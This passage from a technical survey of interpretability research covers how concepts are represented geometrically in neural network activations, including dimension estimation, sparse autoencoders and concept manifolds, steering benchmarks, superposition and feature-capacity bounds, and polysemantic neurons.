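to the squared length of the estimated difference, which is 1 without the error. The estimated direction is then so inaccurate that removing it leaves about two-thirds of the true distance between the averages, which a probe trained on enough new data could use. With 10,000 activations per value, only about 9 percent of the distance would remain.

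Testing a probe on its own training data causes another problem. When there are more coordinates than activations, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. An erasure procedure without separate test data may therefore keep detecting a concept long after the information has gone. With separate test data, the procedure can stop too early if the sample is small, because the new probe is too inaccurate to detect what remains.

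### Experiments that add noise

In an early experiment on images rather than activations, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, 2021) added random noise with a known number of dimensions to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They then applied the maximum-likelihood estimator with five neighbours, which had given a dimension of 21 for the original images.

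| Dimensions of added noise | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 28 | 43 | 78 | 153 | 197 |

The true dimension of the noisy images is at least that of the noise, so the estimates rose in the right order but were far too low. Pope and colleagues attribute this to a lack of samples. They saw a similar ceiling with artificial pictures of dogs from an image generator with a limited number of adjustable inputs. Given 10,000 pictures, the five-neighbour estimate was 29 both for 64 adjustable inputs and for 128. (The number of inputs is only an upper limit on the dimension, so part of the shortfall may be real.)

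A network can learn to ignore noise in its training data. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, reduced images of handwritten digits to 10, 20 or 30 principal components, surrounded them with a border of random pixels, and trained a two-layer convolutional network on them. For both the images and the network's filters, they counted the singular values larger than a hundredth of the largest one. As the noise increased, the count for the images rose steeply, while the count for the filters stayed close to the number of components in the clean images. Experiments with artificial data and with features of CIFAR-10 images gave the same result.

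Zhang and colleagues also proved a version of this for two classes of images, each with $K$ perpendicular patterns. The filter that happens to match a pattern best at the start of training grows along that pattern. The other filters stay small, and none of the filters learns much from the noise. The stable rank of the filters therefore approaches $2K$, even at noise levels that make the stable rank of the data much larger.

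They measured weights, not activations. A low-rank filter matrix limits the rank of the layer's output only before the nonlinear function, which can raise it again. In the proof, the noise is also in separate parts of the image from the patterns and at right angles to them. A concept would be harder to protect from noise that shared its directions.

Very few published experiments, if any, seem to add noise to a language model's activations and then remeasure the rank of one concept. *Less is More* (2025) describes a similar experiment, which added noise to all 768 coordinates of 60,000 activations from the last layer of the language model RoBERTa and repeated the TwoNN estimate of local dimension. The local dimension of such activations was typically about 7. The average estimate was fairly stable at low noise levels, but noise of 0.01 per coordinate shifted the estimates by more than one.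 These estimates describe the whole cloud of activations, so they don't measure how many directions a single concept occupies.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies a subspace for a particular task. The number of directions needed to account for 98 percent of the sum of its squared singular values stayed between 60 and 70 when the number of examples changed. Noise inside the subspace reduced the model's accuracy more than equally strong noise elsewhere. This supports the choice of subspace, but the noise test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether noise would change the estimate of 60 to 70 directions.

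### A measurement procedure

A researcher who wants to report the rank or dimension of a concept could check the result as follows:

1. **Fix the choices.** Choose the layer, token, coordinates, estimator and stopping rule in advance. Use separate data to find a subspace, train the probes and test them.
2. **Calibrate.** Run the estimator on artificial data of known dimension, with the same number of points and coordinates as the real data and a similar amount of noise. If it fails there, its result for the network is not worth reporting.
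3. **Draw a sample-size curve.** Repeat the measurement on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the inputs. A participation ratio that keeps rising needs the correction or more inputs. A TwoNN estimate that rises faster and faster probably reflects noise.
4. **Sweep the noise.** Add noise at several levels, expressed relative to the typical distance between neighbours, and record both the dimension and the accuracy of a newly trained probe. Add it inside and outside the concept's subspace in separate runs. *Geometric Stability* (2026) used 14 levels in a comparable test of similarity measures, with noise only outside the directions that held 90 percent of the variance.
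5. **Compare with matched random controls.** Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels and with random subspaces of the same size. A random subspace with $k$ of $d$ dimensions captures $k/d$ of the total variance on average, but any single one can deviate by chance. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which uses a related score, this scatter shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$. Concepts with few directions therefore need more random controls than concepts with many.

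## Can concept shapes be found without labels?

Most studies of the weekday ring start from sentences about weekdays, an approach that works only for concepts someone has already thought of. Unsupervised methods start from activations for ordinary text or images, with no list of concepts, but they still need an assumption about what a concept looks like. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every sparse autoencoder is built on such assumptions, and that these determine which concepts it can detect. The assumptions behind other unsupervised methods also determine which concepts they can detect.

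| Method | Assumed form of a concept | Choices researchers make in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction with a strength | Number of directions, and how many can be active |
| Mixture of factor analysers | A region with a few directions of variation | Number of regions and of directions in each |
| Bilinear autoencoder | A pattern in the squares and products of coordinates | Number of patterns, and how many directions they combine |
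| Neighbour distance minimization | A subspace perpendicular to all the others | Starting sizes, and when to merge subspaces |

### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of directions $D_i$ of length one. It gives each direction a strength $z_i \ge 0$ and rebuilds the activation $x$ as a weighted sum. Training minimizes

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i z_iD_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathcal R(z)$$

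where $\mathcal R$ penalizes active entries, meaning those with nonzero strength. Some versions instead allow a fixed number of active entries.

A dictionary can rebuild a ring in more than one way. Two directions span the ring's plane, but strengths cannot be negative, so a ring centred on the origin needs at least three entries, usually with two active at a time. The dictionary can also tile the ring with directions that each cover a short stretch. If $n$ directions are evenly spaced around a ring of radius one and only the nearest is active, the largest error is $\sin(\pi/n)$, which is 0.43 for seven directions and 0.10 for thirty. Tiling takes more entries than spanning the plane but activates fewer at a time. Training can therefore favor tiling, since it penalizes active entries and the dictionary often has tens of thousands of entries available.

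Bhalla and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study this choice with a model in which an activation is a sum of points on several manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $m_i$ is a point on the manifold of concept $i$, and $f_i$ places it in activation space. For a sentence about a hot Tuesday, one term would be a point on the weekday ring and another a point on a temperature curve. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent one of these manifolds:

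- In *compact capture*, a fixed group of entries rebuilds the whole manifold, and the group is no larger than the number of dimensions of the flat space containing it.
- In *shattering*, different entries cover different stretches, with little overlap.
- In *dilution*, several entries are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of entries is much larger than compact capture would need.

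They also prove that compact capture is possible under three conditions: $k$ entries span the manifold's flat space, the reconstruction error is small, and every two dictionary entries have an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. An ideal procedure for choosing strengths will then rebuild the manifold from those $k$ entries. The cosine limit is 1/3 for a ring in a plane and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The theorem doesn't show that training produces suitable entries. Its ideal procedure can also use negative strengths, which a sparse autoencoder cannot use.

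### Tests on known shapes and on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial activations built from 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. Each activation had 128 coordinates and was the sum of points on four manifolds. They trained autoencoders with 512 entries, of which between 3 and 25 could be active.

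The score for compact capture was highest with about four active entries. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared entries, and with many more, several redundant entries were active at each point. But four active entries cannot completely capture all four manifolds, because the manifolds' flat spaces have 10 or 11 dimensions in total on average. The score is the share of a manifold's variance explained by a few selected entries, and coarse tiles can also score well. For example, four perpendicular directions, each active for a quarter of a circle, explain about 82 percent of the circle's variance.

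The researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 entries. For known concepts such as colours and years, they added entries one at a time and measured how well these rebuilt the manifold. The score levelled off only after they had added many more entries than the number of dimensions needed to contain the manifold, which indicates dilution. For years, some entries became active every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the same research, describes one entry for cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

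Individual entries differed between autoencoders, but their combined strengths arranged the points of a given manifold in similar ways, as expected if the autoencoders all reconstruct the activations well. The boundaries between tiles therefore depend more on the autoencoder than on the concept, and the name of a single entry can make a continuous quantity look like a set of separate categories.

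### Grouping entries that belong together

Bhalla and colleagues try to recover whole manifolds by grouping entries according to when they are active. They set $s_i=1$ if entry $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't, and fit an *Ising model*, which physicists first used for magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ adjusts for how often an entry is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two entries are linked after accounting for all the others, and is zero if the two are independent given the others. Entries that jointly span a plane tend to be active together and have positive couplings, while entries that tile opposite sides of a ring exclude each other and have negative couplings. Both kinds of link can indicate a shared manifold, so the method groups entries by the size of the coupling and ignores its sign.

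On the artificial data, the groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active entries, and the researchers could recover the shapes from them. For Llama, they used labels to pick the three best entries each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the nine entries by concept, as did a simpler measure of how often one entry is active when another is. Cosine similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find rings, did not separate them. It can fail even in an ideal case, because two perpendicular axes of the same plane have a cosine of zero.

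Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many of the groups are meaningless. Dilution also makes groups harder to separate, because some couplings within a concept are positive and others negative. The researchers also checked each group for a sharp drop in its principal components, which favours low-dimensional concepts.

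*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) finds structure in the dictionary's directions at three scales. At the smallest, directions form parallelograms, such as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", which become clearer when distractions such as word length are removed. At an intermediate scale, entries that are active on similar text, such as mathematics and code, lie in the same part of the space. At the largest, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the whole cloud of directions fall off roughly as a power law, most steeply in middle layers. So directions can reflect broad topics even if their cosines don't show which entries form one ring.

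Another option is to group directions before training. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision models with *block-sparse featurizers*, which switch whole blocks of directions on or off. Three versions described activations more compactly than methods based on single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. One block represented faces, with eyes and noses at different positions within the block. But *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that even if a group has enough dimensions for a concept, training may not put the concept there.

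### Dividing the space into regions

A *mixture of factor analysers* describes an activation by where it is instead of by which directions it contains. Each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a matrix $W_k$ whose columns are the main directions of variation around it:

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon$$

Within a region, the coordinates $z$ and the noise $\epsilon$ follow normal distributions. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as likely as possible. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves does not change the model, so only the subspace they span is meaningful, not any single column.

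In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) trained such mixtures on 100 million activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", in which the directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one for film genres.

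Large concepts often covered several regions. For 670 regions, the researchers asked a language model whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61 percent of cases, and all three did in 20 percent. A chain of flat regions can approximate a curve, so this result is consistent with curved concepts, but also with groups of separate clusters. The researchers gave every region ten directions, partly to keep training manageable, so the method can't show whether activation space has strata of different dimension.

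The interpretability results are encouraging. In the mixture's reconstructions, interpretable pieces made up 96 percent of the total length of all the pieces, compared with 29 percent for sparse autoencoders. But these figures are hard to compare because the mixture had only two pieces to judge, a centre and an offset from it, and the researchers judged the offsets by a different procedure from the one they used for the autoencoder's many entries.

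They also tested whether replacing parts of an activation changes a particular fact, such as the continent the model associates with an entity. The mixture scored 85.7 percent in Gemma, compared with 71.7 percent for a sparse autoencoder. This test used labels to select which parts to replace. The researchers trained the mixture on the benchmark's own training data and took the autoencoder's scores from earlier work, which may have favoured the mixture.

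In the same test, using only the centres hardly changed the results for continent, language and country, but it reduced accuracy from 80 to 39 percent on a task about the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The representation of that position seems to depend on variation within regions.

Covering concepts with regions takes many regions when the concepts combine freely. If ten animals can each have ten colours, giving every combination its own region takes 100 regions, while adding an animal component to a colour component takes only 20 components. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result, that when a dictionary of landmark points covers the sums of two manifolds, the landmarks generally don't lie near either manifold. In their comparison on Llama, a mixture of factor analysers explained about 55 percent of the variance, while the sparse autoencoders they analysed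 explained more than 85 percent.

### Sums of convex regions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that activations in DINO, a family of vision models, form a *Minkowski sum* of convex polytopes. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a triangle or cube, and it is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The Minkowski sum contains every point you can get by adding together one point from each polytope.

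In their example, an image patch might be a mixture of landmarks such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. The argument starts from attention. Each attention head averages vectors from different tokens, using weights that are positive and add up to one:

$$o=\sum_j a_jv_j,\qquad a_j\ge0,\qquad \sum_j a_j=1$$

The result $o$ lies inside the convex region whose corners are the vectors $v_j$, and the outputs of the different heads are then added.

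This holds for any attention module, including one with random weights, so it doesn't show that the regions represent concepts. The vectors $v_j$ also change from image to image, and MLP blocks add outputs that need not be averages. Whether many images share the same landmarks is an empirical question. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports related structure, such as pairs of opposite directions and position information that fits into two dimensions. Patches also kept connected neighbourhoods after the researchers removed the position information. These observations are compatible with convex regions but could also come from curved surfaces.

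The two accounts differ on the weekday ring. In the convex account, the seven days are the corners of a filled heptagon and the points inside are mixtures of days, whereas a ring excludes the interior. Gupta and colleagues found that activations moved inwards when a sentence left the day uncertain. A convex region describes those cases better, but it includes the middle of the ring even if no input produces activations there.

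### Squares and products of coordinates

A single entry of a sparse autoencoder responds on one side of a flat boundary, and adding two entries only produces another flat boundary. *Bilinear autoencoders* can recognize curved boundaries because they use squares and products of coordinates. The value of entry $i$ is

$$z_i=x^\top W_ix$$

and the autoencoder tries to rebuild the table of all products between coordinates, $xx^\top$, instead of $x$ itself. Since $x$ and $-x$ give the same table, it cannot distinguish between them.

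Suppose $W_i$ combines two perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length one:

$$z_i=(w_1\cdot x)^2+(w_2\cdot x)^2$$

On a ring of radius $r$ in the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$, $z_i=r^2$ at every point. One entry can therefore have the same value for all seven weekdays, but that value doesn't identify the day or show whether the days form a continuous ring or seven clusters. To determine either, researchers have to look at the activations projected onto $w_1$ and $w_2$.

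*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the autoencoder on a small Qwen 3.5 model. Atomic entries use one direction each, composite entries combine a limited number, and fully quadratic entries can combine any number. Fully quadratic entries had the lowest reconstruction error and atomic entries the highest. This is only weak evidence that concepts are curved, because more flexible entries would be expected to fit better anyway.

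The rank of the entries depended heavily on the version. Five dimensions captured most composite entries well, while fully quadratic entries consistently had high rank. Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional structure does not emerge unless training requires it. The low rank of the composite entries is partly a result of the method, but the limit applied to the dictionary as a whole, and training determined which entries combined more directions.

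Individual entries were not stable either. They agreed by 15 to 50 percent between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90 percent when the penalties were similar. The autoencoders evidently keep much the same part of activation space but divide it up differently. Selected entries had recognizable themes, including one that placed "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing these structures affects the model's output.

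### Subspaces in which neighbours are close

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole space into perpendicular subspaces. They assume that the values of one concept exclude each other, as weekdays do, and that different concepts vary independently. Their method, *neighbour distance minimization*, looks for a rotation or reflection $R$ that makes each activation's nearest neighbour within every subspace as close as possible:

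$$\min_R\frac1N\sum_s\sum_{n=1}^N\min_{m\ne n}\mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\hat h_m^{(s)}\big),\qquad \hat h=Rh$$

Here $\hat h^{(s)}$ contains the coordinates of subspace $s$.

Suppose activations contain two independent, continuous rings of radius one, each in its own plane. With 10,000 random points, nearest neighbours within the correct planes are typically about 0.0003 apart. If each subspace instead contains one coordinate from each ring, the points spread over a square and neighbours are about 0.009 apart, roughly 30 times as far. The method therefore favours subspaces where the points have low local dimension, but it doesn't require a ring or any other shape.

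Training starts with small subspaces of equal size. The method merges two subspaces when the mutual information between them, divided by their total number of dimensions, exceeds a threshold. Huang and Hahn tested a version of it on a network that compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature per group was active at a time. The method separated the groups almost perfectly into two six-dimensional subspaces. Each group occupied only five dimensions, so the size of a subspace is not a precise estimate of a concept's dimension.

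Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces in GPT-2 Small using circuits that earlier researchers had worked out. For example, one circuit stores the previous token, so patching the subspace that contains it should have a large effect and patching the others should have little. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one accounts for nearly all of the effect. Across five tests, their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for random subspaces, though the alternative did better on some individual measures. In models with two billion parameters, they also report separate subspaces for facts from the prompt and facts learned in training.

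The method assigns each coordinate of the rotated space to exactly one subspace, so it cannot give different concepts overlapping subspaces, though it can find superposition among the values of one concept. It may also merge two concepts that usually occur together, even if the model can change one without the other.

### A common test of recovery

MAxBench, a benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, compares methods that assume different shapes. It covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years, plus a control set of unrelated words such as "window" and "bread". The researchers withhold some values when fitting, such as a whole category of animals, to test whether a method needs a complete list. As in the earlier spline tests, they then move the model's activations towards points sampled from the shape and examine the resulting text.

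A language model gives the text three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, reading fluently and following the original instruction. A fourth score, for diversity, measures how evenly the samples cover the concept's values and categories. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one low score reduces it sharply. For example, fluent text that is always about lions might score 2, 2, 2 and 0.5, for a final score of 1.14.

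The table shows scores averaged over the concepts. "Random scatter" means points spread equally in all directions around the concept's average activation. "Single direction" is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Random scatter | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
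| Single direction | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| PCA | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Differences between values | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |

PCA and differences between values both produce *affine subspaces*, which are flat but need not pass through the origin. Excluding prompting, affine subspaces scored best in three models, and the mixture was slightly ahead in Qwen. None of these results shows a method finding a concept entirely by itself. PCA doesn't need labels for which animal a sentence is about, but it does need sentences about animals. The sparse autoencoder and the mixture learn from general text, but the researchers used examples with and without the concept to pick the relevant entries or region.

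The comparison also puts sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage. Appapogu and colleagues centred the affine subspaces on the concept's average activation but centred the autoencoder's directions on the origin. Removing the offset from the affine methods lowered their scores in all four models, and in the smallest model, even random scatter around the average beat the autoencoder. Part of the difference therefore comes from the concept's location rather than its shape. The mixture has its own centres, but the benchmark used only one of its regions per concept, while Shafran and colleagues found that concepts often cover several. For weekdays, the mixture scored 1.55 in Qwen but 0.32 in Llama.

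Even for weekdays, a curve was not always best. In Gemma-3-27B, a spline through all seven days scored 1.93 and the best affine subspace scored 1.84. In Llama, they scored 1.71 and 1.81. A filled plane can produce text about every weekday as well as a ring can, so the benchmark is a more direct test of whether a method finds the right part of activation space than of whether it finds the right shape. The ten methods compared did not include bilinear autoencoders or neighbour distance minimization.

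## How are concepts spread over neurons and dimensions?

Researchers call a concept *distributed* if it involves many neurons, many independent dimensions or many layers. A concept can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and positive sentiment raises the activity of every neuron by 1/64. This change has length one and always points along $(1,1,\dots,1)$, so the concept has rank one even though it involves every neuron. To count the neurons that a direction $v$ of length one involves, one can apply the participation ratio to its squared entries, which gives

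$$\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

This measure is 4,096 for sentiment in this example and 1 for a direction along a single neuron's axis. A random direction involves about a third of the neurons by the same measure, so a low rank is not evidence of a local code. A high rank also doesn't imply that a concept involves many neurons.

| | Few neurons | Many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **One dimension** | One neuron tracks sentiment | Sentiment shifts every neuron slightly |
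| **Several dimensions** | Seven neurons, one for each weekday | Each weekday has its own pattern across the whole layer |

Rotating activation space can change how many neurons a concept is spread over, but not how many dimensions it occupies. The number of neurons is therefore meaningful only where the axes themselves are, as inside an MLP block. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons.

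A concept can also build up over several layers. If ten layers each add a tenth of the sentiment vector to the residual stream, the result still has rank one, but the neurons responsible are spread over ten layers. Language models seem to recall facts in a similarly distributed way. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so a fact spread over many neurons can still be interpretable.

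### Superposition in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks store more features than they have dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. The networks kept only two features when the features were common, but kept all five when they were rare, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction gives these readings:

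| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the interference in the top two rows. In the bottom row, the same step leaves a positive reading only for feature 2, which is absent from the input. Such errors matter little if features are rarely active. If each is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 2 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one.

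A neuron aligned with feature 1 would also respond weakly to features 2 and 5. Superposition thus became the leading explanation for *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things.

### Storing features and reading them

The number of features a layer can store depends on how later layers read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. A layer *represents* $m$ features linearly if its activation is a weighted sum,

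$$h=\sum_{i=1}^m z_ia_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its representation vector. The features are also linearly *accessible* if each has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with $h$ recovers $z_i$ to within a small error $\varepsilon$.

Suppose at most $k$ features are active at once. If later layers could use any algorithm to read the features, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ would be enough. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that the required number $d$ lies between two bounds:

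$$c_\varepsilon\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk\ \le\ d\ \le\ C_\varepsilon\,k^2\log m$$

The factors $c_\varepsilon$ and $C_\varepsilon$ depend only on the permitted error. The lower bound also requires that $\varepsilon$ is not too small for the given $k$ and $m$.

The square comes from interference. A probe's reading is

$$b_i\cdot h=z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

and in the worst case, all the terms in the sum push the same way. To keep the total below $\varepsilon$, each unwanted dot product must be smaller than about $\varepsilon/k$. Dot products between random vectors of length one are typically around $1/\sqrt d$, so $d$ has to grow roughly as $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. The logarithm allows for the unluckiest of the many pairs.

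With a million features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies $k\log(m/k)$ by 8 but $k^2\log m$ by 100. The total number of features matters much less because it appears only inside the logarithm. Even with linear reading, a layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active together. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a threshold and a nonlinear function to each probe does not help much, so nearly the same limit applies to a single neuron in the next layer.

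These bounds guarantee accuracy for every combination of $k$ features. If the interference terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a model that tolerates occasional mistakes may need far fewer dimensions. The theorem also can't be used to make estimates for actual models, since nobody knows how many features are active at once.

The proof implies that the representation vector of one feature must be nearly perpendicular to the *probe* vectors of the other features, but need not be nearly perpendicular to their representation vectors. For example, let "cat" have representation vector $(1,0)$ and "happy" have $(1,1)$, which are only 45 degrees apart. The probe vectors $(1,-1)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "happy" read the two features without interference. Garg and colleagues show that such arrangements are possible when a layer stores many more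 features than it has dimensions. A large cosine between two concepts' representation vectors therefore does not show that a model confuses the concepts.

### How many clouds fit in a layer

So far, each feature has had a fixed vector, but the activations for a concept usually form a cloud. *Manifold capacity* measures how many clouds a flat boundary can separate. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky developed the theory in 2018. If each of $P$ clouds in $N$ dimensions is randomly assigned to one of two groups, the capacity is the largest $P/N$ at which a flat boundary through the origin can usually separate the groups.

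For single points, the limit is 2. For clouds, it also depends on their dimension $D$ and their radius $R$, expressed as a fraction of the distance from the origin to the cloud's centre. If a boundary has a random orientation, the centre is typically about $1/\sqrt N$ away from it, while the cloud extends about $R\sqrt{D/N}$ towards it. What matters is the ratio of the two, $\kappa=R\sqrt D$. For small $R$ and large $D$, the capacity $\alpha$ is approximately given by

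$$\frac1\alpha=(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the area under it to the left of $\kappa$. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this gives the following limits:

| Radius | Dimension | $\kappa$ | Capacity | Separable clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 2.00 | 8,192 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.52 | 2,100 |
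| 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 0.20 | 820 |

Doubling the radius reduces capacity as much as quadrupling the dimension does. If the radius grows without limit, the boundary has to run parallel to all $D$ directions of every cloud. This leaves $N-PD$ dimensions in which to separate $P$ points, so $P=2(N-PD)$ and the capacity is $2/(1+2D)$. With 25-dimensional clouds, only about 160 could be separated.

These limits are far below the exponential numbers of features possible in superposition because the task is harder. Manifold capacity requires a boundary for an arbitrary grouping, such as dogs, Tuesday and justice on one side and cats, Friday and mercy on the other. Superposition requires only a separate probe for each feature, though several features may be active at once. The table shows how radius and dimension trade off, but it does not give the number of concepts a model can hold, because the groupings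 a model needs are not random and related concepts have related clouds.

### Concepts in low-variance directions

Methods that keep only the directions with the most variance may discard concepts. Suppose a concept has two equally common values that are 2 apart along one direction, with little spread around each. Suppose also that 50 unrelated directions each have a variance of 4. The concept then contributes only about 1 of the total variance of about 201. PCA set to keep 99 percent of the variance would keep the 50 unrelated directions and drop the concept, although a linear probe could read it almost perfectly.

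Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, found a related pattern in 17 language models. For each of the 27 concepts in Park and colleagues' word pairs, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between the final-layer activations for the two words in a pair. They compared these directions with the eigenvectors of a matrix that measures the spread of the unembedding vectors, which are the vectors a model stores for the words it can produce.

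One can summarize where a direction lies by going through the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest until they account for half of the direction's squared length. These eigenvectors held an average of 76 percent of the total variance for random directions and 93 percent for concept directions, so concept directions lay much more along low-variance eigenvectors. The difference varied widely between models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figure was 71 percent for random directions and nearly 100 percent for concept directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 77 percent for both, though a measure based on the whole distribution still showed a shift towards low variance.

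Subtracting two activations could produce this result artificially, because it cancels whatever the words in a pair have in common, including shared high-variance components. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with directions from sparse autoencoders in three models and from linear probes in two, and the pattern remained. They excluded probes on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, because those probes failed to learn most of the concepts.

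By contrast, differences between the unembedding vectors themselves lay mostly in high-variance directions. Park and colleagues' theory may explain this difference. In their theory, a concept's vector in activation space is its unembedding vector with the component along each eigenvector divided by the variance along that eigenvector. For example, components of 3 and 1 along directions with variances of 9 and 1 become 1/3 and 1, so the larger component is now in the low-variance direction.

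Acharya and colleagues suggest that low-variance directions allow a model to change concepts with less damage to grammar. In Gemma and Llama, adding the high-variance part of a concept vector harmed text prediction more than adding the low-variance part did. Probes for parts of speech did better with high-variance directions in six of eight models, but the Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse, so the explanation does not hold for every model.

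These experiments measured the variance of the unembedding vectors, not the activations, so they directly show a risk only for methods that keep the top components of those vectors. PCA on activations orders directions differently, and whether it loses a concept depends on the inputs. In OLMo, for example, the top ten directions missed most of the contrast between positive and negative sentiment. Testing how well a new probe can predict the concept from the discarded components would reveal such a loss.

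### The case for neurons with one job

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons. Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher who wrote it, had helped make the original case for superposition. One famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes, which appear in both.

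He attributes most remaining cases to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. One language-model neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret after improvements to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same.

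The audits of language models gave these figures:

| Model | What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons with an adequate automatic explanation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with two related jobs | About 7% |
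| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles not yet understood | About 2–4% |

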